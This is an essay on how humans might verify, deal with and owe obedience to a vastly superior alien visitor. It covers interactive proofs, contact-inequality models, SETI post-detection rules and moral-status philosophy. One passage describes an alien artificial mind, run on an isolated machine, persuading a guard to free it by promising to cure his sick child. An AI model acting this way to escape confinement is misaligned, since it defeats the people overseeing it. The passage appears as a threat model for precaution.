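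Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and Adi Shamir used it in 1990 to prove the theorem that computer scientists write as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions on which an untrusted party with unlimited computing power can convince a fast checker that uses random numbers. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. (Here "moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

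Shamir's theorem shows that a powerful being could prove its answers to a much weaker questioner for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, in the board game Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Working out who can force a win from a given position may take an enormous amount of time but needs little memory, so a visitor that knew the answer could convince someone with a laptop. Questions outside PSPACE have no interactive proof of this kind. For instance, no such procedure could let that person check every true claim that a program runs for ever.

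A related method would help with the trillion-line proof about odd perfect numbers. If the visitor wrote the proof in a formal language and rewrote it in a form that spreads any mistake throughout the text, a computer could almost certainly detect a mistake by reading a few randomly chosen places. If it found none, the specialists would have excellent reason to believe the theorem, though they still wouldn't understand why it is true. They would also have to make sure the visitor's files were safe to open.

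### What the visitor wants

Ann begins each of these checks with a complete description of the graphs or the switches and ends with something she can work out for herself. She couldn't check the claim "I mean you no harm" this way. Suppose the visitor gave her a full diagram of its brain. An interactive proof might show what a brain with that diagram would do in a given situation within a fixed number of steps, but it couldn't show that the diagram was of this visitor's brain. It also couldn't establish what counts as harm. People disagree about whether ending ageing would be good for humanity, and a proof can't settle the matter unless someone first supplies a definition of "good". Whether people should defer to the visitor's view of what is good is a separate moral question.

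Wolpert hopes to ask an alien whether there are things that humans can't conceive, but humans would face a similar difficulty with the answer. Nobody could turn the question into a calculation, so they couldn't check what the alien said in this way.

A long record of correct mathematics would not show that the visitor was honest about its intentions. A hostile visitor that knew we could check its proofs would have good reason to get them right, just as a con artist promptly repays the first small loans. If honest and hostile visitors are equally likely to pass a test, passing it doesn't change the odds that a visitor is honest. The visitor would give us better evidence by doing something a hostile visitor would be less likely to do than an honest one, such as giving up a weapon it could have used against us. But we might not know whether it had other weapons, and a patient enemy might accept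 a small loss for a large gain later.

Humans could partly check many of the visitor's most useful claims. If it offered a drug to prevent dementia, doctors could run a five-year trial to see whether the drug works and whether it harms patients in that time. The trial wouldn't show what the drug does after thirty years, or whether the visitor chose it for those later effects. A cautious government could give the drug to a few thousand volunteers and wait thirty years, but millions of other people would develop dementia in the meantime.

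## What to expect from contact and whether to seek it

Nobody knows whether aliens will ever visit, but astronomers can still ask what kind of civilisation humans would probably meet first. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), they look for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology such as radio signals, laser light or industrial pollution in a planet's air.

### Old civilisations and young ones

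Suppose that half of all civilisations last 100 years and the other half last 10,000, and that they arise at random times. At any moment, about 99% of existing civilisations will be long-lived, because each of those lasts a hundred times as long. An astronomer who detected a civilisation at random would almost certainly have found a long-lived one.

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, built a model on this idea. They assume that a civilisation faces the same risk of ending every year, however old it is, as a radioactive atom does. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, in which most civilisations die young and a few last very long. They also assume that our chance of detecting a civilisation is proportional to how long it lasts. If *L* is a civilisation's lifetime and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the mean lifetime, the share of civilisations with lifetimes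 close to *L* is proportional to:

e^(−*L*/τ) among all civilisations, which has a mean of τ

*L* × e^(−*L*/τ) among those we detect, which has a mean of 2τ

So detected civilisations live twice as long, on average, as the population they come from. We would find each one at a random point in its life, and the chance that it is already older than ours works out as:

chance that it is older = e^(−our age ÷ τ)

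This chance is about 90 per cent if the mean lifetime is ten times our present age, but only 37 per cent if it equals our present age.

Nobody knows the mean lifetime of civilisations, and the only evidence is that ours has lasted this long. Kipping and colleagues therefore considered every possible mean up to some maximum, gave less weight to those that would make our survival surprising, and averaged the results. They found that contact is more likely than not to be with an older civilisation if the maximum is above about 2.7 times our civilisation's present age. Before taking our survival into account, they weighted each possible mean, τ, in proportion to 1/√τ. Using 1/τ, another common choice, would raise the threshold to about 3.3 times our present age.

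How we measure our age matters more. Humans have sent out radio signals for about a century, which puts the threshold at about 270 years. But distant astronomers with good enough telescopes might have noticed our settlements long before that. If our detectable age is 10,000 years, the threshold is about 27,000. Kipping and colleagues see no obvious reason why the mean couldn't be billions of years, in which case almost every contact would be with an older civilisation. They call this contact inequality, by analogy with inequality of wealth. If humans are of median age, the oldest 1 per cent of civilisations make about 4 per cent of first contacts.

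### Whether age brings ability

An older civilisation is not necessarily more advanced. Early humans, for example, made stone hand axes to much the same design for more than a million years. Kipping and colleagues concede this point, though they say the obvious expectation is that an older civilisation would have more advanced technology.

A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on age, is that present telescopes couldn't detect a civilisation like ancient Rome even around the nearest star, so any civilisation we do detect has probably reached something like our level. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) adds that a being able to travel between the stars can already do something we can't. But these arguments only set a minimum, and a civilisation that sends a radio signal could still have worse medicine than ours.

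Kipping and colleagues also assume that civilisations don't become much harder to detect as they age. *Against the Empire* (2008) cites the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's complaint that people accept this assumption uncritically. *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* conjectures that all sufficiently advanced civilisations camouflage their planets because some of the others are aggressive. We would then detect only primitive civilisations.

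Kipping and colleagues reply that they are describing only detectable civilisations, so one that vanishes completely no longer counts. This keeps their mathematics valid, but a civilisation's "lifetime" then means the time before it hides, which might be only a few centuries. Their better reply is that hiding would take deliberate effort and a lot of resources. Human radio leakage has been falling, but our pollution, satellites and growing energy use could still reveal us.

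### Dying civilisations and expanding ones

Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (from the Greek for "last"), argues that the first civilisation we detect will probably be unusually bright, and perhaps close to its end. He reasons from cases in which the objects astronomers found first or most easily were rare. The first planets confirmed outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the collapsed remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 confirmed by December 2025 do. Giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye, but less than one percent of all stars.

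In his model, civilisations are usually quiet but may have a brief loud phase. The distance at which we can detect something grows with the square root of its brightness, so the volume of space in which we can detect it grows with the power 3/2:

loud detections ÷ quiet detections ≈ share of time spent loud × (loud brightness ÷ quiet brightness)^(3/2)

If civilisations are loud for a millionth of the time, the loud phase has to be 10,000 times as bright as the quiet one before we would detect more civilisations in the loud phase than in the quiet one. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would have to release 1 per cent of its lifetime's energy in about four days.

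Kipping suggests that a global nuclear war would be the brightest thing humans could produce, but it would fall far short of this. By common estimates, all the world's nuclear weapons hold about as much energy as humanity uses in a week or two. Exploding them over four days would make us only a few times brighter than usual in total, though the flashes might stand out more at some wavelengths. Still, unusually bright objects have misled astronomers often enough that the idea should be taken seriously. If Kipping is right, our first contact could be with a civilisation that was no wiser than ours and had already destroyed itself by the time its light arrived.

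Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, expect contact to be with a much stronger party. They assume that lifeless matter must pass through several hard steps to become a civilisation, and that each step usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* such steps in time *T* is then proportional to *T*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Since many stars will shine for much longer than the sun, most civilisations should arise long after today, and ours seems strangely early.

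Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that some civilisations expand rapidly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new ones from arising there. Civilisations like ours can then arise only early, before the expanding ones fill the universe. Because we see no expanding civilisations, the researchers infer that these spread at a large fraction of the speed of light and so arrive soon after their first light does. They estimate that expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and could meet ours in 200 million to 2 billion years.

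The estimate depends on the claim that we are early, which is doubtful if planets of small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for complex life. Hanson and colleagues answer that this objection assumes advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. If they are right, we may have no quiet neighbours to detect in the meantime. They calculate that we should expect our galaxy to have ever contained another quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them starts to expand.

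None of these models makes it likely that we will meet anyone far behind us. A civilisation that had spread across thousands of galaxies would almost certainly be vastly superior to us, but we could infer much less about the sender of a faint signal from another star.

### Why humans don't trade with ants

People who expect a superior being to crush or ignore us sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), writing about advanced AI, asked why we don't. The usual answer is that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did, we could take it.

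Grace thinks this is wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, dig tunnels, carry glue into cracks and leave our kitchens on request. We can't get these services by force, because killing the ants won't clean the pipe. Paying them would also be cheap. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million could live on 2 kilograms of sugar a day, which costs about $3. Grace estimates from how fast ants strip a carcass that such a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour.

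In Grace's view, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the concepts for a bargain or the memory to keep a promise. (Rove beetles can use the ants' signals, but they use them to get food without giving anything back.) Humans do have language, so a superior being could make us an offer. It might be unable to explain most of its ideas to us, but a bargain requires only a few. Her example is "go over there and we won't kill you", which would benefit both sides.

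Grace herself raises a harder objection. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas an advanced AI might eventually do everything that humans can. The same could be true of an alien visitor, which might then have less use for us than we would have for talking ants. Grace replies that an AI might become powerful before it can do everything we can. That is some comfort with a machine that improves gradually, but little with a visitor that arrives fully capable.

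Communication also doesn't guarantee that one species will stay useful to another. People can direct a horse far better than an ant, yet tractors still replaced most farm horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

### Alloys, maps and land

A visitor that does everything better than we do could still gain by trading with us. The economist David Ricardo gave the reason in 1817. Suppose that in a day the visitor can make 1,000 alloys or 500 maps, while a group of humans can make 1 alloy or 2 maps. The visitor is 1,000 times as good at making alloys and 250 times as good at making maps. But it gives up 2 alloys for every map it makes, while the humans give up only half an alloy, so the humans have what economists call a comparative advantage in maps.

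Any price between half an alloy and 2 alloys for a map leaves both sides better off. Suppose that the visitor wants 2 maps a day and that the price is 1 alloy each:

| | Visitor has at the end of the day | Humans have at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 996 alloys and 2 maps | 1 alloy |
| With trade | 998 alloys and 2 maps | 2 alloys |

The humans double their income, and the visitor gains 2 alloys a day, which is only 0.2% of what it produces. The visitor could easily lose more than that by explaining what it wants and checking the maps for mistakes.

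Ricardo's argument also assumes that neither side can take the other's property. Grace is right that nobody can steal a skill, but a visitor could steal the land humans live on. If that land would yield the visitor 10 alloys a day, taking it would mean a net gain of 8 a day after losing the 2 from trade, unless the visitor lost more than that through fighting, damage or the distrust of other civilisations.

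The humans could offer to move and rent the land to the visitor. At a rent of 6 alloys a day, they would earn three times what they earned from maps, and the visitor would keep 4 alloys a day, twice what it gained from the maps. The visitor would still do better by seizing the land if that cost less than 6 alloys a day. The lower the rent, the less a war has to cost for the visitor to prefer renting. But the humans can't make this offer if they have nowhere else to go.

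A civilisation fifty light years away would need a great many resources to ship alloys here or send an army to take our land, but comparatively few to send a radio message. It could trade knowledge with us if each side had something to teach the other and could wait a century for a reply.

### Humans who serve ants

A visitor might not care about profit and might only want to help, asking us what to do. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist concerned with superintelligent AI, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even then we might be unable to give it good instructions. He imagines humans who faithfully do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. Seven of these humans describe their lives in short memoirs.

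In the first memoir, a human builds bridges for his ant colony and spears any anteater that comes near. Humans in his world study only jobs that ants can conceive of, so when the ants begin to die of a disease, the humans have no idea what to do. In the next memoir, humans are free to do as they please and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

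In three other memoirs, the humans learn about infectious disease and identify the fungus that is killing the ants. The first group does nothing about it because its duties still cover only bridges and anteaters. The second may only give the ants information. It can tell them where to find food, but it can't explain infection. The third may act on its knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. It leads infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

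The remaining humans have more freedom. Some treat the anthill as sacred but may change anything else, so they spread through the galaxy to defend the ants. The ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. Other humans obey a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. On its orders, engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster.

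The stories show how hard it is for a weak party to get the full benefit of a stronger one's abilities and still decide what the help is for. The ants get no medicine if they allow only what they can understand, but if they allow more, someone else decides what is good for them. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want from space travel has an answer, because an ant that understood the question would be a very different creature.

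People have an advantage over ants because we know that there are things we don't understand, and we can describe the results we want. A patient can ask a surgeon to remove her appendix without knowing how the anaesthetic works, and she can refuse if the surgeon admits that the operation will leave her blind. We could similarly ask a visitor to prevent dementia by any method and to warn us of every effect we would mind. This partly answers Conitzer, but as with the anteater farms, the visitor might satisfy every word of the request in a way that nobody had thought to forbid, with effects that it couldn't explain to us.

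Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident that a superior mind would be only a little beyond a gifted specialist with a lifetime to study. If it were, we could understand its proposals with effort and take part in the decisions. He also concedes that some outcomes in the memoirs may be acceptable, even though they waste many opportunities. Ants whose helpers lead infected workers away are still better off than ants with no helpers, and we might reasonably settle for a visitor that did only things we could understand.

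### Helpful, harmless and harmful visitors

Humans can't design an alien to want to help them, so they have to prepare for aliens that don't. Baum and colleagues sorted possible encounters by whether they would benefit humanity, harm it or make little difference. They list more ways for contact to go badly than well, but they warn that the number of ways doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

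The smallest benefit would come from learning that someone else exists. A cooperative civilisation might also teach us science or tell us how others had avoided destroying themselves. Some encounters would make little difference. Aliens might hide in the asteroid belt, or we might pick up a broadcast that turned out to be the equivalent of old television. A signal could also be so ambiguous that researchers never agree whether it came from aliens, and the dispute would cancel out the benefit.

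Selfish aliens could harm us, but Baum and colleagues point out that impartial aliens could be dangerous too. If they valued all lives equally, they might destroy us because the same resources could support more lives of another kind. If they valued ecosystems, they might judge that the Earth would be better off without us. If they valued civilisations, they might attack early to protect others from our expansion. Aliens could also hurt us by accident. A disease from another planet might spread among people with no resistance to it, though a germ that evolved among aliens might be unable to infect humans.

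Baum and colleagues offer one reason for optimism. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year would multiply by about 10^43 in 10,000 years, and no civilisation could find room for that, even by spreading at the speed of light. They infer that civilisations that last must have given up exponential growth and would have less need of our resources.

The first part is right, but giving up exponential growth doesn't have to make a civilisation peaceful. It could still spread as fast as its ships allow and use up every planet it reached. Baum and colleagues recognise this exception, which closely resembles the expanding civilisations that, according to Hanson and colleagues, are rare but already hold almost half of the universe. So the argument is reassuring only about civilisations that have stopped expanding, which are not the ones most likely to come here.

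### Whether to send messages

METI, the deliberate sending of messages to aliens, could make any of these encounters happen sooner. The Nobel Prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle opposed it because he feared an attack. The geographer Jared Diamond called astronomers who were preparing such signals naive and even dangerous, because people who discover unfamiliar humans or apes have often killed, enslaved or displaced them. Human history is a small and possibly misleading sample, as Kipping and colleagues note, but it shows that intelligent beings can behave this way.

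Supporters of transmitting can answer that silence has disadvantages too. If every civilisation only listens, nobody hears anything. Some writers suspect that aliens are already watching and will speak only once we have shown that we want to talk. A civilisation that knew how to survive nuclear weapons or engineered diseases might save us with its advice, and we might need that advice soon.

Another common defence of METI is that it's too late to hide, because our radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century and anyone within a hundred light years might have noticed them. But a beam aimed at one star can be far stronger than leakage that spreads in all directions. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a receiver could detect a beam 10,000 times as strong from 100 times as far away. Deliberate messages can therefore alert civilisations that our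 leakage would not.

The defence is stronger if the aliens are vastly superior to us. Living things have kept the Earth's air rich in oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, and a civilisation with excellent telescopes could have detected it long before humans invented radio. Staying silent would mainly hide us from civilisations that have weaker instruments or aren't looking in our direction, though a very powerful civilisation might not be looking either.

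Baum and colleagues want a formal analysis of the risks before anyone decides whether to seek contact, but they admit that nobody has the numbers for one. Even without numbers, there is a good reason to wait, because humanity can send a message later but can't recall one it has sent. The delay would also matter fairly little in most cases. A question and answer with a planet fifty light years away takes a century, so twenty years of study first would lengthen the wait by only a fifth. Waiting would be a mistake if humanity were to need help within decades and someone very close could give it.

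If people send messages, Baum and colleagues advise them to begin with simple mathematics. Earlier messages have included the structure of DNA, which a hostile listener might use to design a weapon. They also recommend cutting greenhouse gas emissions, partly so that distant observers won't take us for a civilisation that expands without restraint, though they acknowledge that there are much stronger reasons to cut them.

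### Messages that nobody can make safe

Even listening carries some risk, because a message could do damage from a distance. Baum and colleagues give the examples of a computer virus and instructions for a machine that turns out to be dangerous. A friendly message could also cause harm. Aliens might describe their diseases to help us protect ourselves, and someone on Earth might use the description to make one.

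In a 2018 paper, the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty. A few pages of text or pictures can be printed on paper, where no hidden program can run. But a huge compressed file may be unreadable without a computer, and the message might be an artificial mind that offers to answer questions once it is running. Engineers could run it on an isolated machine, but it might persuade a guard to let it out, perhaps by promising to cure the guard's sick child.

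Checking a message for malicious code wouldn't fully protect us either. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen adapted Turing's proof about which programs stop to show that no program can recognise every computer virus. Any scanner would misjudge a program that spreads only if the scanner declares it safe. People can still prove many simple programs harmless, but a vastly superior sender could presumably write one far too complicated for us to analyse.

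Hippke and Learned nevertheless thought the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they favoured reading a message. That seems right for anything people can read on paper. Running an unknown program is riskier, because its sender could choose what it does and we have no way to judge the sender's motives. We could keep the file and decide in a hundred years, when we might have better tools.

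### What astronomers have agreed to do

The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent organisation, first adopted rules for handling a detection in 1989 and shortened them in 2010. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), its SETI committee set up a group in 2022 to update the rules. The result is the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026).

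Under the International Academy of Astronautics' eight principles, a researcher who finds a possible signal should first try to confirm it, ideally with other organisations that use different instruments. Nobody has to disclose these checks until they are complete. Once the investigators agree that the evidence is genuine, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should store the data in at least two places and seek international protection for the radio frequencies involved. The academy will also keep a committee of specialists in science, law, ethics and communication to advise after a detection.

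Under the seventh principle, researchers should send no reply until international consultations, held through the United Nations and similar bodies, have settled whether to answer and what to say. In announcing the declaration, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) described a reply as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. The rule is sensible because everyone would share the danger of a bad answer. But the academy has left the consultation procedure to a separate agreement, which governments may find hard to write quickly with the whole world watching.

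The rules are also easy to ignore. Denning, Michael Garrett and colleagues, who worked on the new version, describe the 1989 declaration as a voluntary framework, and the academy cannot punish anyone who ignores its successor. Garrett, who chairs the SETI committee, says in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else. That astronomer may never have heard of the rules and might post the news online before anyone has checked it.

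A footnote excludes messages sent to extraterrestrials (METI) before a confirmed detection. Astronomers should therefore wait for the United Nations before replying to a confirmed signal, but they can message any star before a detection without breaking these rules. The difference has some justification, because a reply to a confirmed signal is much more likely to reach someone. But the sender of an unprompted message knows even less about who might receive it, and still exposes everyone on Earth to whoever does.

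Openness could also conflict with safety. The academy wants the report on a confirmed detection to include any information found in the signal, and it encourages open publication of the data. Publication would let thousands of experts look for mistakes, but if the signal contained a dangerous program, it would also let anyone get a copy and run it. Secrecy might not work for long, since other observatories could record the message from the same source. A compromise would be to publish the discovery at once and hold back any executable part until specialists had examined it, though nobody could be sure they had found everything.

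The ban on replies suits a signal from fifty light years away, because a few years of debate would add little to the fifty years a reply would take to arrive. If aliens already in orbit asked in English for permission to land, they would expect an answer much sooner and might interpret silence as an answer.

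## Whether superiority would give a claim to human obedience

Suppose the aliens in orbit land, give good advice for a few years and then start giving orders. They could defend the orders by claiming that their interests outweigh ours, that their judgement should replace ours, or that they have a right to rule us. Any of these claims could be true without the others. An ambulance crew treats a man with severe burns before a woman with a sprained wrist because he has more at stake, but that doesn't make him an authority on medicine. A patient may trust her doctor's judgement completely, but the doctor can't operate on her against her will. A mayor may have the right to close a street even if one of its residents is wiser than the mayor and has more to lose.

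### Whether its interests would count for more

Many people think we may harm an animal if the benefit to others is large enough, but may not treat a person this way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked what would become of this view if beings from another galaxy stood as far above us as we stand above animals. He distinguished three degrees of protection that a creature might have:

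1. Nobody may sacrifice it for the sake of any other creature.
2. Others may sacrifice it for creatures above it, but not for its equals.
3. Others may sacrifice it for its equals as well as for creatures above it.

People usually claim complete moral protection for themselves and give animals the weakest kind. Nozick suggested that humans might have a level of protection between the two. The rule against killing one person to save five others would then protect us from one another, but not from a superior alien that needed our organs.

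The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, doubted that meat-eaters have to accept this. They may think that animals lack protection because animals fall below a fixed level of understanding, not because they understand less than humans do. Similarly, a fairground ride may admit anyone taller than 1.2 metres, and people who meet that requirement still qualify when someone much taller joins the queue.

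Nozick used another imaginary creature against utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest total well-being. His utility monster gains far more from consuming something than others lose by giving it up. If a loaf of bread is worth 1 unit of well-being to a hungry person and 1,000 to the monster, utilitarianism seems to require giving the monster every loaf, even if everyone else starves.

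Real creatures get less from each extra loaf. If the first loaf gave Nozick's monster 1,000 units of well-being, the second 500 and the *n*th 1,000/*n*, then after a thousand loaves the next one would do more good elsewhere, and humanity could easily spare that many. His objection therefore depends on a creature that never has enough. The creature must also have an enormous capacity for well-being, and an alien could outperform humanity at nearly every task yet feel nothing.

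A mind that ran much faster than ours might come closer to being the utility monster. The 2026 essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* mentions "super-beneficiaries", artificial minds whose experiences are so fast or intense that their claims dominate any total. If a visitor's feelings ran a million times as fast as ours, an hour's headache would feel to it like 114 years of pain. If Ann also had a headache and owned the only painkiller, she should probably give it to the visitor. That conclusion follows from counting equal amounts of pain equally, so it doesn't rank the visitor above her. It also doesn't entitle the visitor to take the painkiller by force.

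### Degrees and thresholds of moral status

A visitor that claimed a higher moral status would be making the stronger claim that its pain matters more than the same amount of ours. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks that moral status comes in degrees. According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism* (2016), Savulescu accepts that on this view smarter people have more of a right to live, and that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" rather than continue the human line. Most people would reject the view if a hospital used it to choose between two human patients.

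The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds instead that status depends on a threshold. On his view, anyone who can act on reasons and answer to others for what they do is a person, and all persons have equal status, however far their abilities exceed the threshold. The philosopher John Rawls had compared this kind of equality to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre. Buchanan adds that equal status wouldn't guarantee all the same rights. A society of very capable beings might restrict some activities to those who could manage them, as ours restricts driving to qualified drivers.

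*Gorgons Visit Earth*, a Speaking of Research blog post by a defender of animal experiments, treats moral agency as a threshold and applies it to aliens. The Gorgons, who see our finest cities as we see ant mounds, debate whether to perform harmful experiments on people. The author argues that if they have no morality, asking what they would think permissible is as pointless as asking a lion. If they have one, they will recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us alone. Robert Jones objected in the comments that children become moral agents gradually, so there might also be "super" moral agents. The author replied that a scale can have degrees and still have a limit, as nothing can be colder than absolute zero. But absolute zero is a lower limit, and Jones was asking whether moral agency has an upper one.

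Nicholas Agar, a philosopher of human enhancement, argues that there may well be a moral status above that of persons, since rocks have none, mice have some and persons have more. We can't describe this higher status, but a mouse couldn't describe what puts us above it either. However, as with Locke's series of creatures, the highest beings could reason the same way even if nothing was above them. Agar concludes that humans should not create beings with a higher status, because they might be justified in sacrificing us. We would have no such choice about an alien that already existed.

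The philosopher Jeff McMahan has raised a more serious problem with the threshold. If mental abilities make the difference between a mouse and a person, it is suspicious that they stop mattering at a level that nearly every human adult happens to reach. One possible answer is that experimenting on people is wrong because they can understand the proposal and refuse, and a visitor's greater intelligence doesn't make a person's refusal count for less. This might explain why the threshold lies where it does, but it doesn't cover babies, who can't refuse and whom most people want to protect just as strongly.

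### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. If a vastly superior visitor reasoned as Hume did, it might treat us kindly and still regard nothing on Earth as ours.

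Hume reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who follow them. People with limited goods and limited generosity do better if they leave each other's belongings alone, because each could otherwise harm the others. A visitor that could take anything without being harmed would gain nothing from such a rule.

A neighbour who takes furniture from a woman who woke up paralysed is still a thief, even though she can no longer resist. Hume could reply that the theft is still unjust because she belongs to a society whose other members would resent it and might be next. That reply would not work for humanity as a whole unless other civilisations were watching.

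Hume's own historical example is harder for him to explain. He wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over the people they found in America tempted them to imagine themselves in this position and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. He seems to have thought they overestimated their superiority. But even if nobody in America could have resisted them, taking the land would have been no less unjust. Rough equality of power may explain why people began to follow rules of justice, and its absence may explain why the strong so often break them, but equality is a poor test of whom the rules protect.

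If Hume is right that there is no justice between the visitor and us, then we can't owe it obedience as a matter of justice either. *What can we say about the cosmic host* similarly distinguishes norms, which several parties uphold because each expects the others to, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes derived God's right to rule from irresistible power rather than from creating people, which suggests that an irresistible alien would have the same right. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of a robber with a pistol is a good answer. The victim has to hand over his purse, but if he could safely hide it, he would have no duty to give it up. Superior power gives people a reason to comply for as long as it threatens them.

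### Aliens who would manage us well

Williams thought it would be crazy to debate the rights of aliens who wanted to eat us, since we would simply defend ourselves, as we would against a tiger. Aliens who had come to help would also be an easy case, if we could recognise what they did as help. Cases in between are harder, such as the benevolent visitors he imagined, whose faces seethe with what look like worms and who want to live very close to us and make the world more disgusting.

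In Williams's main example, the aliens are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable, and far more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's species, or too much cultural independence, leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expected people to divide into collaborators and resisters. He asked whether people who condemn favouritism towards our own species would join the aliens on principle, and not just because resistance would fail.

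The collaborators would need arguments that both they and the aliens accepted. Some philosophers believe that the correct moral principles are those that any rational being could accept. Such principles might recommend only that the two species keep their distance and leave each other alone. But if we had to live together, the aliens might know from long experience that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice. Anyone committed to the shared principles would then have to agree that the prejudices should go.

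Williams went further and imagined that the aliens might conclude, from everything they knew about us, that we could never be reformed and that this part of the universe would not improve until they removed us. He didn't claim that they would be right. But people who had given up favouring humans couldn't rule out that their reluctance to agree was another self-serving prejudice. He wrote that "Which side are you on?" then seems to be the only question left.

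Williams's argument works best against utilitarians, who judge everything by its results. Other people can hold that killing innocent persons for the sake of a better world is wrong, and apply this to every species, including the aliens. They can also hold that nobody may alter the minds of competent adults without their consent. They could then resist the aliens just as they would resist human rulers with the same plans, without appealing to loyalty to their own species. Williams doubted that shared principles would necessarily protect us, and he was right that nobody can guarantee it. But neither the aliens' benevolence nor their success elsewhere shows that the principles would fail to protect us.

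### Whether there is a cosmic point of view

Someone might reply to the resisters that humans are unimportant in the scheme of things and should make way for something better. Williams denied that anything is important or unimportant in the scheme of things. When Bertrand Russell wrote mournfully about the tiny Earth and the pitiless expanse of the universe, Williams thought he was treating human activities as failing a test of cosmic significance, when no such test exists. Things can only matter from someone's point of view, and human life matters from ours. People who put humans first therefore need only say that humans are more important *to us*, not that they are more important absolutely.

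A vastly superior being would know more about the universe than we do, but on this account it wouldn't speak for the universe. It would have its own point of view, which we might respect.

Many utilitarians appeal to an impartial observer who takes equal account of everyone's suffering. Williams asked what it would be like to take on all the world's suffering at once, even for a few seconds. He thought it would be unendurable, and that anyone guided by the experience would annihilate the planet. Savulescu and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer both answered that the observer would take account of happiness too. Grau replies that a decent person who really felt all that pain would find little consolation in the pleasure.

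Grau may be right about people, but this doesn't discredit impartial judgement. A public health official can compare the deaths from two diseases without feeling every one of them. A superior mind might even be able to attend to every creature's suffering without breaking down, and the limits of human sanity would then have no bearing on whether its conclusions were correct.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* contain a better objection. If people can judge from the human point of view that humans matter more, they can also judge from it that humans do not matter more. Williams's denial of a cosmic point of view means that neither side can appeal to one, so it can't settle which of them is right.

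### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

Williams compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against assimilation. He argued that we already have an ethical idea of loyalty to our own species but rarely need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. Someone who hears that human beings are in a burning building will want to rescue them without asking about their intelligence or self-awareness.

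Singer saw this as the attitude of people who stand by their tribe, race or country, right or wrong. Grau quotes his reply to Williams's question, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever conclude that removing humanity was the only option. But he held that if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should accept it.

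McMahan makes a more limited criticism in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor. He accepts that special relations can justify partiality, but only in proportion to how much they matter. A parent has much stronger reason to help her own child than to help a stranger. Merely sharing a species, like merely sharing a race, is a very weak tie. He adds that partiality affects whom we should help more than whom we may harm. A parent may save her own child first, but her reason not to kill a stranger's child is about as strong as her reason not to kill her own.

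McMahan was writing about animals, but his distinction is useful for thinking about aliens. Loyalty might allow a lifeboat crew to pick up a drowning human before a drowning alien. It would give them little excuse for pushing the alien under, and it wouldn't justify killing peaceful settlers from space. People could still defend themselves against an alien attack, but they may do the same against human attackers.

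Williams saw differences between favouring humans and racism. Racists who had to justify themselves usually invented facts about other people's intelligence or morals, while "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. Racists also treated the question as how "we" should treat "them", though the others could speak for themselves. With animals, Williams said, how we should treat them is the only question there can be. But articulate aliens could ask why humans should come first and expect an answer. He recognised that this would be a new kind of question about the human prejudice, and it makes the comparison with racism harder to avoid.

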